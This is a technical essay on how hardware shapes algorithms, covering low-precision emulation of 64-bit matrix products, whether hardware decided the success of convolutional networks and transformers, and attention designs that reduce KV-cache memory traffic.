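Another response is to emulate 64-bit matrix products on low-precision units. In the Ozaki scheme of 2012, a program splits each matrix into slices of a few bits per number, multiplies the slices exactly and adds up the results. With 8-bit integers, each matrix needs seven or eight slices, so one 64-bit product takes dozens of 8-bit products.

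Ozaki-II, introduced in 2025, needs fewer matrix products. It scales the numbers to integers and works with their remainders after division by several small numbers, called moduli. For example, to multiply 17 by 23 with the moduli 7, 11 and 13, the program multiplies the two remainders for each modulus and takes the remainder of the result again, which gives 6, 6 and 1. The only number below 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 with these remainders is 391, the correct product. For 64-bit precision, the product of the moduli must exceed 2¹⁰⁷. This takes 14 moduli of up to 256, and one matrix product on 8-bit integers for each.

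Then NVIDIA cut 8-bit integer speed as well, from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 150 trillion on the B300. Uchino and colleagues adapted the method to 8-bit floating-point units, which remain fast. The 8-bit floating-point format can represent consecutive integers only from −16 to 16, so the program splits each remainder into two parts and needs three products per modulus, or 36 with 12 moduli. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the approach to 4-bit units.

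Świrydowicz and colleagues measured the gains on three GPUs. The table shows the speed of multiplying square matrices in trillions of FLOP/s, with the speed-up in brackets.

| GPU | Emulation | *n* = 1,024: native → emulated | *n* = 16,384: native → emulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 8-bit integer, 16 moduli | 38.3 → 6.7 (0.17×) | 69.1 → 123.9 (1.8×) |
| NVIDIA B200 | 8-bit integer, 16 moduli | 27.1 → 7.7 (0.29×) | 35.9 → 131.1 (3.7×) |
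| NVIDIA GB300 | 8-bit floating point, 12 moduli | 1.05 → 4.6 (4.4×) | 1.10 → 63.8 (58×) |

Emulation helps mainly with large matrices, because splitting and reassembling *n* × *n* matrices takes on the order of *n*² operations, while multiplying them takes on the order of *n*³. The 58-fold speed-up on the GB300 is mostly due to its slow native 64-bit arithmetic. With emulation, the GB300 is only 1.8 times as fast as a B200 without it.

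The method also needs a lot of memory. For *n* = 40,960, the three matrices take about 37.5 GB, and emulation with 16 moduli adds 83 GB. Emulation can also lose accuracy. The researchers multiplied the columns of one matrix by widely varying powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which leaves the exact product unchanged. The native result stayed the same, but the emulated one became less accurate and eventually badly wrong. However, unlike native arithmetic, emulation gave identical bits on all three GPUs.

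Researchers disagree about whether emulation can replace 64-bit hardware. Świrydowicz and colleagues cite papers in which Matsuoka argues that it can, across scientific computing. They estimate that less than 10% of the field would benefit, because only one of their 11 applications and benchmarks spends most of its time on large 64-bit matrix products. They work at AMD, which plans to sell a chip with strong 64-bit arithmetic, but their measurements support a narrower role for emulation. NVIDIA advertises 200 trillion FLOP/s for emulated 64-bit arithmetic on Rubin, six times the native speed, but that figure applies only to matrix products.

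### Old ideas and slow adoption

In most of these cases, the central idea was older than the software that made it common. Hong and Kung published their bound 11 years before LAPACK came out, and blocked algorithms were familiar by then. Iterative refinement predates AI chips by about 70 years. The original Ozaki scheme appeared five years before NVIDIA's first matrix units. Ozaki-II is an exception, because its inventors designed it when fast low-precision units were already common. These cases are all successes, so they can't show how often hardware shifts when no suitable idea exists.

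Adoption has become faster where the change affects only one routine. LAPACK came about a decade after the first caches in scientific machines. Mukunoki and colleagues adapted the Ozaki scheme to matrix units in 2020, three years after they appeared, and the 8-bit floating-point version of Ozaki-II followed about a year after NVIDIA announced the B300. An application that already calls a BLAS matrix product can use emulation with little rewriting. Changes that affect a whole program take longer. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, recall that some scientists clung to vector supercomputers and others resisted splitting programs across many processors. They add that much scientific software is still written for older machines, partly because research teams lack stable funding to rewrite it.

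The new methods mostly solved the same mathematical problems as the old ones and gave the same answers. Blocking changes the order of the work, and communication-avoiding programs may repeat some of it. Refinement and emulation change the precision of the intermediate steps but are meant to produce the same 64-bit result. Programmers could therefore test each new method against the old one and usually tell when it failed.

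## Did hardware choose the neural networks that won?

Unlike the old and new programs in scientific computing, two neural network designs trained on the same data give different results, and one may be better. So when one design displaces another, it can be hard to tell whether it suits the problem better or only suits the chip better.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) named this problem. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argued that these lotteries can delay research by making good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ones. The essay's main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but the field did not widely accept these networks until GPUs made them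 practical to train, more than two decades later.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind share many of Hooker's concerns. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, they also present the opposing view that deep learning won fairly, because its results kept improving as researchers gave it more computing power.

Two tests can help separate these explanations. If a design is better in itself, it should still win when it and its rival use the same number of FLOP, since this removes any difference in how fast a chip runs them. If hardware decided the outcome, the ranking should change from one chip to another. Neither test is perfect. Comparing at equal FLOP doesn't correct for the years researchers may have spent tuning the more popular design. Histories of AI also mostly cover designs that won, which creates survivorship bias. To find out whether hardware eliminated better designs,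 researchers would need to know how the losing designs would have performed on chips that nobody built.

### Convolutional networks and GPUs

A convolutional network analyses an image by applying small grids of weights, called filters, at every position. In 2012 one such network, AlexNet, won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it in five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 gaming GPUs, as they report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

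Convolution suits a GPU because it uses each weight many times. AlexNet's third layer applies each filter at 13 × 13 = 169 positions. With 128 images in a batch, the GPU uses every weight in this layer more than 21,000 times per training step, so reading the weights takes little time compared with the arithmetic.

Memory was a tighter limit, and it shaped the network's wiring as well as its size. Each GPU had only 3 GB, too little for the network the researchers wanted, so they put half of the filters on each card. To limit traffic between the cards, they had the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer received the outputs of both cards, while those in the second, fourth and fifth layers received only the outputs of their own card. The split network had a top-five error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-GPU network with half as many filters in most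 layers, and it trained slightly faster.

It is less clear that hardware made convolutional networks win. Krizhevsky and colleagues credited GPUs, and they expected better results simply from faster GPUs and larger datasets. But the dataset of 1.2 million labelled images was also new. A simpler activation function, the operation applied to each neuron's output, cut the number of training steps to a sixth in a test on a smaller network. Convolutional networks also have an advantage on any chip, because they need far fewer weights than networks that connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer. And GPUs were not the only option. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out that Google's DistBelief system trained networks on tens of thousands of CPU cores in the same year. GPUs probably decided when convolutional networks won, by making them affordable to a university group. We can't tell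 from the contest how the rival methods would have done with as much computation.

Gholami and colleagues suggest that memory kept shaping networks after AlexNet. They plotted how much memory well-known models needed for training and observed that researchers designed new models each time GPU memory grew. They attribute this to most researchers using whatever fits on one chip, because splitting a model across several is complicated.

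This is plausible, but the plot is weak evidence for it. Model sizes and GPU memory both grew over the period, so they would appear to move together even if neither affected the other. Chip makers may also have added memory because customers wanted to train larger models. The same paper reports that the largest transformers grew 410-fold every two years from 2018 to 2022, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled. Companies with enough engineers evidently got around the limit, as Gholami and colleagues acknowledge. Memory capacity also limits a model's size more directly than its type, so it explains little about why one architecture replaced another.

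### Depthwise convolutions

Splitting AlexNet's filters between two cards also saved arithmetic, because many filters processed only half of the previous layer's channels (the outputs of its individual filters). Designers of networks for phones later took this to the limit with depthwise convolution, in which each filter processes a single channel. A second step, called a pointwise convolution, then mixes the channels at each position.

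Suppose a layer has *C* channels of input and *C* of output, and its filters are *K* × *K*. At each position, a standard convolution needs *K*²*C*² multiplications. The depthwise step needs *K*²*C* and the pointwise step *C*², so together they need this fraction of the standard number:

(*K*²*C* + *C*²) / *K*²*C*² = 1/*C* + 1/*K*²

With 3 × 3 filters and 256 channels, the saving is a factor of 8.7. The table shows the roofline model applied to this example on a V100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of 2017. The calculation assumes 16-bit numbers, counts one read of each input and one write of each output, and leaves out the weights.

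| Operation | FLOP per position | FLOP per byte | Limit | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 3 × 3 | 1,179,648 | 1,152 | arithmetic | 9.4 nanoseconds |
| Depthwise 3 × 3 | 4,608 | 4.5 | memory | 1.1 nanoseconds |
| Pointwise | 131,072 | 128 | memory | 1.1 nanoseconds |

Splitting a standard convolution into a depthwise step and a pointwise step cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 8.7 but the time by a factor of only about 4. The depthwise step does 3% of the remaining arithmetic but takes half of the remaining time. The problem is worse on matrix units, because a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution can use at most 9 of the 128 rows in a TPU's matrix unit, according to *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021).

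Bonnaerens, Freiberger and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-aware mobile building block evaluation for computer vision*, compared the two kinds of convolution on five processors. They trained 130 randomly chosen networks of each kind to detect whether a photograph contains a person, then plotted accuracy against running time. Depthwise networks were better for a given number of FLOP, and also on a phone's CPU and GPU. On a server GPU and on an Intel vision chip, standard convolutions were better. When the researchers matched networks by FLOP, the depthwise ones took twice as long on the Intel chip and 1.85 times as long on a small NVIDIA GPU. (The times for the phone and the Intel chip come from a prediction tool and not from direct measurement.)

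Other GPU comparisons show the same pattern. In *LowFormer* (2024), a network with standard convolutions ran about as fast as a depthwise one despite needing four times as many operations. *GPUNet* (2022) reports a network that matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B2, a well-known depthwise design, at nearly twice the speed, even though it had more weights and needed more FLOP. *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) argues that software is partly responsible, because low-intensity layers are hard to program well on chips with high balance points.

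This is the clearest case of hardware changing a ranking, since the same two designs rank differently on different chips. But both designs stayed in use. Depthwise convolutions remained common on phones, and designers of networks for data centres changed some layers back to standard convolutions.

### Recurrent networks on Google's first TPU

Until the late 2010s, most networks for speech and language were recurrent. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a state, which summarizes what it has processed so far. The most popular type was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to keep in the state and what to discard.

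Google began using its first TPU in 2015, only for running trained networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) plots six of the company's networks on a roofline. The chip could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but its memory delivered only 34 GB/s, so it had to do about 1,350 multiply-adds for each byte of weights to reach full speed. The roofline limit in the table counts each multiply-add as two operations.

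| Network | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Roofline limit (trillion operations per second) | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Fully connected, second | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM, first | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM, second | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional, first | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| Convolutional, second | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

Both LSTMs were memory-bound and ran at less than 5% of the chip's peak speed. Their intensities equaled their batch sizes, 64 and 96, so larger batches would have helped. But users were waiting for the answers, and the developers of one LSTM application limited response time to 7 milliseconds.

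The two convolutional networks were compute-bound in principle, but only one came near the chip's peak speed. The other spent about 35% of its time waiting for weights, mostly in four fully connected layers. Some of its convolutional layers also had too few channels to fill the matrix unit.

Hardware doesn't seem to have quickly decided which networks Google used. Convolutional networks suited its TPUs better than LSTMs or fully connected networks did, but in July 2016 they made up only 5% of the chips' work, while LSTMs made up 29% and fully connected networks 61%. The TPU's poor fit with those two types resulted partly from its 15-month development. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the faster memory of a contemporary GPU would have lowered the balance point from 1,350 to 250 and roughly tripled the average speed. Chip researchers were focusing on convolutional networks at the time,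 perhaps because of their success in contests. All nine papers on neural network chips at a leading computer architecture conference in 2016 covered convolutional networks, and only two mentioned any others.

### Transformers and LSTMs

In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which replaced the LSTM in most language work within a few years. Developers can train with large batches because no users are waiting, but an LSTM still needs its state after one token before it can finish processing the next. About half of its weights multiply the input, and the chip can apply those to a whole text at once. The other half multiply the previous state, so the chip must apply them one token at a time. A transformer has no such state, and the complete text is already available in training, so the chip can process all of its tokens together.

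The difference grows as developers add chips. Suppose 64 V100s share a batch of 512 texts of 1,024 tokens, so each GPU gets eight. A transformer can use each read of the weights for all 8,192 tokens on the GPU. The recurrent half of an LSTM can use each read for only eight tokens, one from each text, and the GPU must run 1,024 such steps in sequence. A V100 needs about 139 tokens per read to keep its matrix units busy, so this half can reach at most about 6% of peak speed unless its weights stay in on-chip memory.

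A larger batch is only a partial solution. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that returns diminish beyond a certain batch size, about one to two million tokens for their largest transformers. That is only two to four times the batch in the example. (Some newer recurrent models avoid the wait during training.)

Hardware therefore gave transformers an advantage, but they also win without it. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and compared models with equal numbers of weights, and so roughly equal FLOP per token. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but were worse at later ones. This is probably because an LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state, while a transformer can look up any earlier token.

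Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how this gap depends on scale. They trained both types at a range of sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and recorded the loss, a measure of prediction error. They estimated that even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9. With *C* for the FLOP spent on training, the rest of the loss followed these curves:

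transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Because the transformer's loss falls faster, its advantage grows with the amount of training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many FLOP as the transformer to reach a moderate loss and 29 times as many to reach a lower one. Setting the two curves equal shows that this ratio grows as *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28, so each tenfold increase in training multiplies it by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gap of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets, and they attribute a gain of 352 times at 2023 budgets to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers.

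The last two figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. They depend heavily on the exponents. When the researchers changed the difference between the exponents by 25%, their estimate of the total gain from all the innovations they studied moved from 3,360 times to as little as 485 times or as much as 35,860 times.

The experiments may also have put LSTMs at a disadvantage. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow the gap. Training signals travelled back through only 32 tokens of text in the LSTMs, while the transformers could use all 128. But the short texts may have helped the LSTMs, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

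These results still suggest that hardware speed was the smaller part of the transformer's advantage in large training runs. If a GPU ran an LSTM at a tenth of the FLOP/s it reached with a transformer, the transformer would reach the same loss about 770 times as fast at 2017 scale, and hardware would account for only a factor of 10. In a small experiment with a gap of 7.9, the same tenfold difference in hardware speed would account for more than half of the advantage on a logarithmic scale.

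Hardware also had an indirect effect. Transformers showed most of their advantage only in large training runs, which fast chips made affordable. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a design may look unimpressive in small tests. This supports Hooker's claim that poor hardware can make a good idea look like a failure.

### The cost of using a different chip

When a chip suits an algorithm, the algorithm may have come first. Google started its TPU project after estimating that speech recognition networks could double its need for data centres, so it designed the chip around networks that had already succeeded. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* describes a program that designs chips with smaller matrix units to suit EfficientNet. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a feedback loop in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come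 to dominate, and companies then build chips even more specialised for them.

Designs outside this loop may never get a fair test. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks for recognising images, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. They may have failed for other reasons too, but finding out would take a lot of computing time because they run so slowly.

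In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues measured how hard it is to move code between types of chip. They took more than 60 functions, both common and rare, from each of three popular software libraries for neural networks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. They ran the libraries' own tests on an NVIDIA GPU and a Google TPU.

| Library | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | On the TPU |
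|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that did run, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. One function that sorts numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. Common functions failed about as often as rare ones.

The slowdowns probably overstate the difficulty of real projects. The tests were short, so fixed overhead, such as moving data to the chip and preparing code for it, made up much of the time. A long training run spreads this overhead over many steps. The study also tested software from 2022 and 2023, which the developers have since updated.

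JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, ran almost all of its functions on the same TPU, and 92% of them were faster there than on the GPU. Across the libraries, functions most often failed because nobody had written a version for that chip. Software may therefore explain much of what looks like a hardware lottery, and developers can change software without waiting years for a new chip.

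## Which attention designs does slow memory favour?

Transformers avoid the LSTM's step-by-step computation in training but not in decode, where the chip rereads the KV cache for every new token. With long texts and many users, rereading the cache can take longer than reading the model's weights. Since 2019, researchers have redesigned attention several times to reduce this memory traffic.

### Why larger batches don't help

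An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel. For each token, every head computes a query, a key and a value, each typically a list of 128 numbers. To process a new token, a head multiplies its query by the key of every earlier token, which gives one score per token. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the chip can cache them.

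Since each sequence has its own cache, doubling the number of users doubles both the attention arithmetic and the cache traffic. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated how many memory accesses decode needs per arithmetic operation. For sequences of *n* tokens, a model of width *D* and a batch of *B* sequences, the number is on the order of:

*n*/*D* + 1/*B*

A larger batch shrinks the second term, which comes from the weights, and leaves the first unchanged.

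Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B model caches 328 kilobytes (KB) of keys and values per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Its 16-bit weights take up about 144 GB. The cache reaches the same size once the sequences in a batch total about 440,000 tokens, for example with 64 users at 6,900 tokens each. Beyond that point, most of the traffic comes from the cache. This is why the intensity of decode as a whole falls as texts get longer. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) derives this relationship in detail.

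### Sharing keys and values between heads

The arithmetic intensity of attention in decode depends on how many query heads use each stored key and value. If a head works with lists of *d* numbers, one key and one value take up 4*d* bytes in 16-bit storage. Multiplying a query by the key takes 2*d* FLOP, and adding the value to the weighted sum takes another 2*d*. If *g* query heads share the same key and value, the chip reads them once and uses them *g* times:

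intensity = 4*dg* / 4*d* = *g* FLOP per byte

In standard multi-head attention, every query head has its own keys and values, so the intensity is 1. The H100's balance point is 295, so this attention can use at most 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic speed. Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all query heads share one set of keys and values. This raises the intensity to the number of query heads and shrinks the cache by the same factor.

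Shazeer tested the idea on a translation model with eight heads and enlarged another part of the network to keep the number of weights the same. On a Google TPU, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The eightfold cut in the cache can't fully explain this 12-fold speedup. Translation quality on the development set fell slightly, from 26.7 to 26.5 on the standard BLEU scale. Shazeer also tried shrinking the cache by using fewer heads or shorter keys and values, but those models scored only 25.8 to 26.2.

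Multi-query attention hardly changed training time, which was 13.0 microseconds per token instead of 13.2. A developer who looked only at training speed and quality would have little reason to choose it. Its main advantage is lower memory traffic during decoding, so it is a clearer example of hardware changing a ranking than most of the older neural networks.

But models that share a single set of keys and values can be hard to train. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several of these multi-query models from scratch. Training was unstable, and all of the models failed when they were later fine-tuned on long texts. The researchers proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values.

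They tested it on T5-XXL, a Google model with multi-head attention. To convert the model, they averaged the keys and values within each group and continued training for 5% of the original number of steps. The table shows the average score on seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks.

| Attention in T5-XXL | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
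| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

With eight groups, the converted model kept most of the speed and lost almost no quality. The evidence is limited, because Ainslie and colleagues did not compare it with a grouped-query model trained from scratch, and they consider their measure of summary quality flawed. Grouping also suits servers with several GPUs. When eight GPUs divide the heads of a multi-query model, each needs its own copy of the single set of keys and values. With eight groups, each GPU can hold the keys and values for one group, so no copying is needed.

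Many later models adopted grouped-query attention. In Qwen-2.5 72B, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so the intensity is 8. That is still less than 3% of the H100's balance point.

### Latent attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek took a different approach in 2024 with multi-head latent attention. For each token and layer, its DeepSeek-V3 model stores a compressed latent vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. All 128 query heads share these 576 numbers. Each head has its own matrices for turning the latent vector into a key and a value, so the heads can still attend to different information.

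If the chip rebuilt all these keys and values for every new token, it would lose the benefit of the small cache. It can avoid this by changing the order of the multiplications. If *q* is a head's query, *c* a stored latent vector and *W* the matrix that turns it into a key, then:

*q* · (*Wc*) = (*W*ᵀ*q*) · *c*

On the left, the chip has to apply *W* to every earlier token. On the right, it applies the transposed matrix once, to the new query, and then multiplies the result by each latent vector. The same change works for the values, since the chip can add up the latent vectors first and expand only the sum.

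For each earlier token, a head then performs 2 × 576 FLOP for the score and 2 × 512 for the weighted sum, or 2,176 in total, so 128 heads perform 278,528 FLOP. The 576 numbers take up 1,152 bytes, which gives an intensity of about 242 FLOP per byte. That is 82% of the H100's balance point. It is above the balance points of the H200 (206) and Rubin (208), so latent attention at 16 bits would be compute-bound on those chips.

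The table compares the designs for a layer with 128 query heads and 128 numbers per head. The times are calculated assuming that an H100 reaches its full memory bandwidth.

| Attention design | Cache per token and layer | FLOP per byte | Time per cached token and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 65,536 bytes | 1 | 19.6 nanoseconds |
| Grouped-query, 8 heads per group | 8,192 bytes | 8 | 2.4 nanoseconds |
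| Multi-query | 512 bytes | 128 | 0.15 nanoseconds |
| Latent | 1,152 bytes | 242 | 0.34 nanoseconds |

Latent attention has the highest intensity, but multi-query attention is still faster because it reads less than half as many bytes. Part of latent attention's intensity comes from extra arithmetic, since multiplying a query by 512 compressed numbers takes four times as many FLOP as multiplying it by a 128-number key. Memory-bound chips have spare compute for this arithmetic, but doing more of it isn't a benefit in itself. The case for latent attention over multi-query attention therefore depends on quality.

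The extra arithmetic slows prefill, which is already compute-bound. In *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), Yun and colleagues simulated both orders of multiplication on a system of 32 B200s. The new order made attention up to 103 times as fast in decode, but made it take up to 2.2 times as long in prefill. They therefore use the original order for prefill and the new one for decode, with the same weights.

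The smaller cache also lets each chip serve more users. The table uses the cache sizes per token that Zhao and colleagues report for 16-bit storage.

| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Time to read it on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | grouped-query | 516 KB | 52 GB | 15 ms |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | grouped-query | 328 KB | 33 GB | 10 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent | 70 KB | 7 GB | 2 ms |

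DeepSeek-V3 has the smallest cache of the three models, even though it has the most weights, 671 billion. Operators can shrink any of these caches further by storing numbers in fewer bits. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) estimates that 8-bit storage halves the cache with little loss of accuracy. The same study could not confirm latent attention's speed advantage in its tests because of problems with the serving software.

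### Dividing the latent vector between GPUs

Latent attention has the same weakness as multi-query attention when the heads are split across several GPUs. Each GPU still needs the complete latent vector, so adding GPUs doesn't reduce how much cache each one reads. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) proposed grouped latent attention to solve this. In its simplest form, it replaces the latent vector with two vectors of half the size, each serving half of the heads. Two GPUs can then store one vector each.

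They also proposed grouped-tied attention, a variant of grouped-query attention that stores one set of numbers and uses it as both the value and half of the key. The other half of the key encodes position, and all heads share it. This roughly halves the cache and doubles the intensity.

The researchers trained models of up to 1.47 billion weights with each design. The table gives results for the largest size. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. Accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks.

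| Attention design | Perplexity | Accuracy | Cache per token and layer, one GPU | Cache on each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 10.31 | 60.1% | 8,192 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Grouped-query | 10.20 | 60.2% | 2,048 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
| Grouped-tied | 10.13 | 60.2% | 1,152 bytes | 640 bytes |
| Latent | 10.26 | 59.1% | 1,152 bytes | 1,152 bytes |
| Grouped latent | 10.22 | 60.0% | 1,152 bytes | 640 bytes |

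Multi-head attention had the largest cache and the highest (worst) perplexity, so a smaller cache didn't reduce quality in this experiment. The ranking of the other designs is less certain. In the 876-million-weight models, grouped latent attention scored 57.5% and latent attention 56.7%, but latent attention rose to 57.8% when the researchers used 48 numbers instead of 32 to encode position. All these models are also far smaller than commercial ones.

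The speed measurements support the roofline calculation. On an H100, latent attention reached 610 trillion FLOP/s in decode, 62% of the chip's peak, while grouped latent attention reached 360 trillion. Grouped latent attention was still about 20% faster than DeepSeek's software for latent attention, because it does about half as much arithmetic for the same amount of data.

The gap grew to a factor of two when the chip processed two tokens of a sequence at once, as it does when checking guesses about the next tokens. Each read of the cache then serves twice as many queries, which pushes latent attention well past the balance point and makes it compute-bound. Grouped latent attention only comes close to the balance point. A design that suits a chip in ordinary decode can therefore require too much arithmetic when the software changes.

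With eight GPUs and 64 simultaneous requests, grouped latent attention produced up to twice as many tokens per second as DeepSeek's design. That test used eight latent vectors of 256 numbers each, which together take up four times as much space as DeepSeek's single vector, although each GPU reads only half as much. Zadouri and colleagues tested quality mainly with two vectors, so the speed and quality results come from different designs.

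### Does attention still need special hardware?

Because standard attention has low intensity, chip researchers have proposed special hardware for it, such as memory chips with small built-in processors. Yun and colleagues argue that recent models no longer need such hardware, partly because latent attention runs close to the balance point at any batch size. They put its intensity at about 200 FLOP per byte, lower than the figure above because they also count the memory traffic for the scores.

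Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, uses 8 of 256 experts per token in each layer. Each expert therefore processes on average 1/32 of the tokens in a batch, so keeping the arithmetic units busy takes a batch 32 times as large as it would if every expert processed every token. On B200s with a balance point of 281, that is about 9,000 sequences.

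Such a large batch is possible only if the cache is small. Yun and colleagues calculated that the memory of 32 B200s can hold 124 sequences of 8,192 tokens for GPT-3, which uses multi-head attention, and 7,360 for DeepSeek-R1, which uses latent attention. Storing DeepSeek-R1's weights in 8 bits frees enough memory to fit the full batch. Latent attention and MoE therefore work well together, and the main bottlenecks become the links between chips and the uneven use of experts.

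Ma and Patterson, writing half a year later, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They list MoE, long texts and reasoning models among the trends that increase demand for memory capacity and bandwidth, and recommend placing processors close to memory.

Batch size explains much of this disagreement. Yun and colleagues assume a large service that can collect thousands of requests. In their simulations, though, processors inside the memory sped up the experts when each GPU had fewer than 32 sequences, which can happen when users need very fast answers. Their conclusion is convincing for large services with texts of moderate length, but most of their evidence comes from simulations with sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.

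An algorithm that runs at the balance point wastes little of the chip, but it can still be slow on long texts. With one million tokens, DeepSeek-V3's cache would take up 70 GB, and an H100 would need 21 ms to read it for every new token. Reading all the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in the first example takes the same time.

### Reading only part of the cache

Sparse attention reads only some of the stored tokens, so it moves less data from memory. In long texts, most of the attention usually goes to the first few tokens, the most recent ones and a small selection of those in between. The simplest method keeps only a window of recent tokens, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this harms reasoning over long texts. Deleting tokens that seem unimportant is also risky, because they may matter for a later query. Newer methods therefore keep the whole cache and select which parts to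 read for each new token.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that does this with a small additional network, the indexer. The indexer has its own short queries and keys. It gives each earlier token *s* a score for the new token *t*:

score(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × max(0, *q*ⱼ · *k*ₛ)

Here *q*ⱼ is the query of the indexer's *j*th head, *w*ⱼ is that head's weight and *k*ₛ is the earlier token's key. Attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. With 131,072 tokens cached at DeepSeek-V3's size per token, this cuts the main attention's reading from 9.2 GB to 144 MB per new token. All 128 main attention heads use the same selected tokens, so each latent vector the chip reads still serves all of them and the intensity stays high.

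DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model instead of training a new one. According to *IndexCache* (2026), DeepSeek first trained only the indexer to imitate the model's full attention, then turned on the selection and trained everything together. As with grouped-query attention, developers can convert a finished model, which makes the design much cheaper to adopt.

The method saves bandwidth but not capacity, because the whole cache has to stay available. Although the indexer needs little computation, it still has to score every earlier token in every layer, so it becomes a bottleneck in very long texts. *IndexCache* proposes reusing one layer's selection in several others. *HISA* (2026) changes how the indexer searches but leaves the attention step as it is. *AttentionIndex* (November 2026) also speeds up the search and measures what share of the full scan's choices it still finds.

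DeepSeek's next models also addressed memory capacity. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines two kinds of attention layer. One merges the cache entries of every few tokens into one and then selects which merged entries to read. The other merges many more tokens into each entry and reads every entry. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 layers that merge 128 tokens into each entry, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). With a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 merged entries. Both kinds of layer also read a short window of recent tokens uncompressed.

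With a context of one million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 10% as much cache as V3.2 and 27% as much arithmetic per new token. DeepSeek says the V4 models' cache is about 2% of what a common grouped-query design would need.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes three ways to shrink a cache, and their effects multiply. A designer can make each entry smaller, merge several tokens into one entry or let several layers share the same entries. V4.1-Flash uses all three. It also stores most of the cache in 4 bits and converts the numbers back before attention, so the chip doesn't need fast 4-bit arithmetic to benefit. To limit the indexers' work, one layer in the second half of the network scans the whole text and picks a pool of positions (16,384, for example) and later layers search only that pool.

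The part of the cache that grows with the text now takes up 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit into 0.9 GB. That is about a quarter as much per token as in V4-Flash and 1/79 as much as in DeepSeek-V3. The arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

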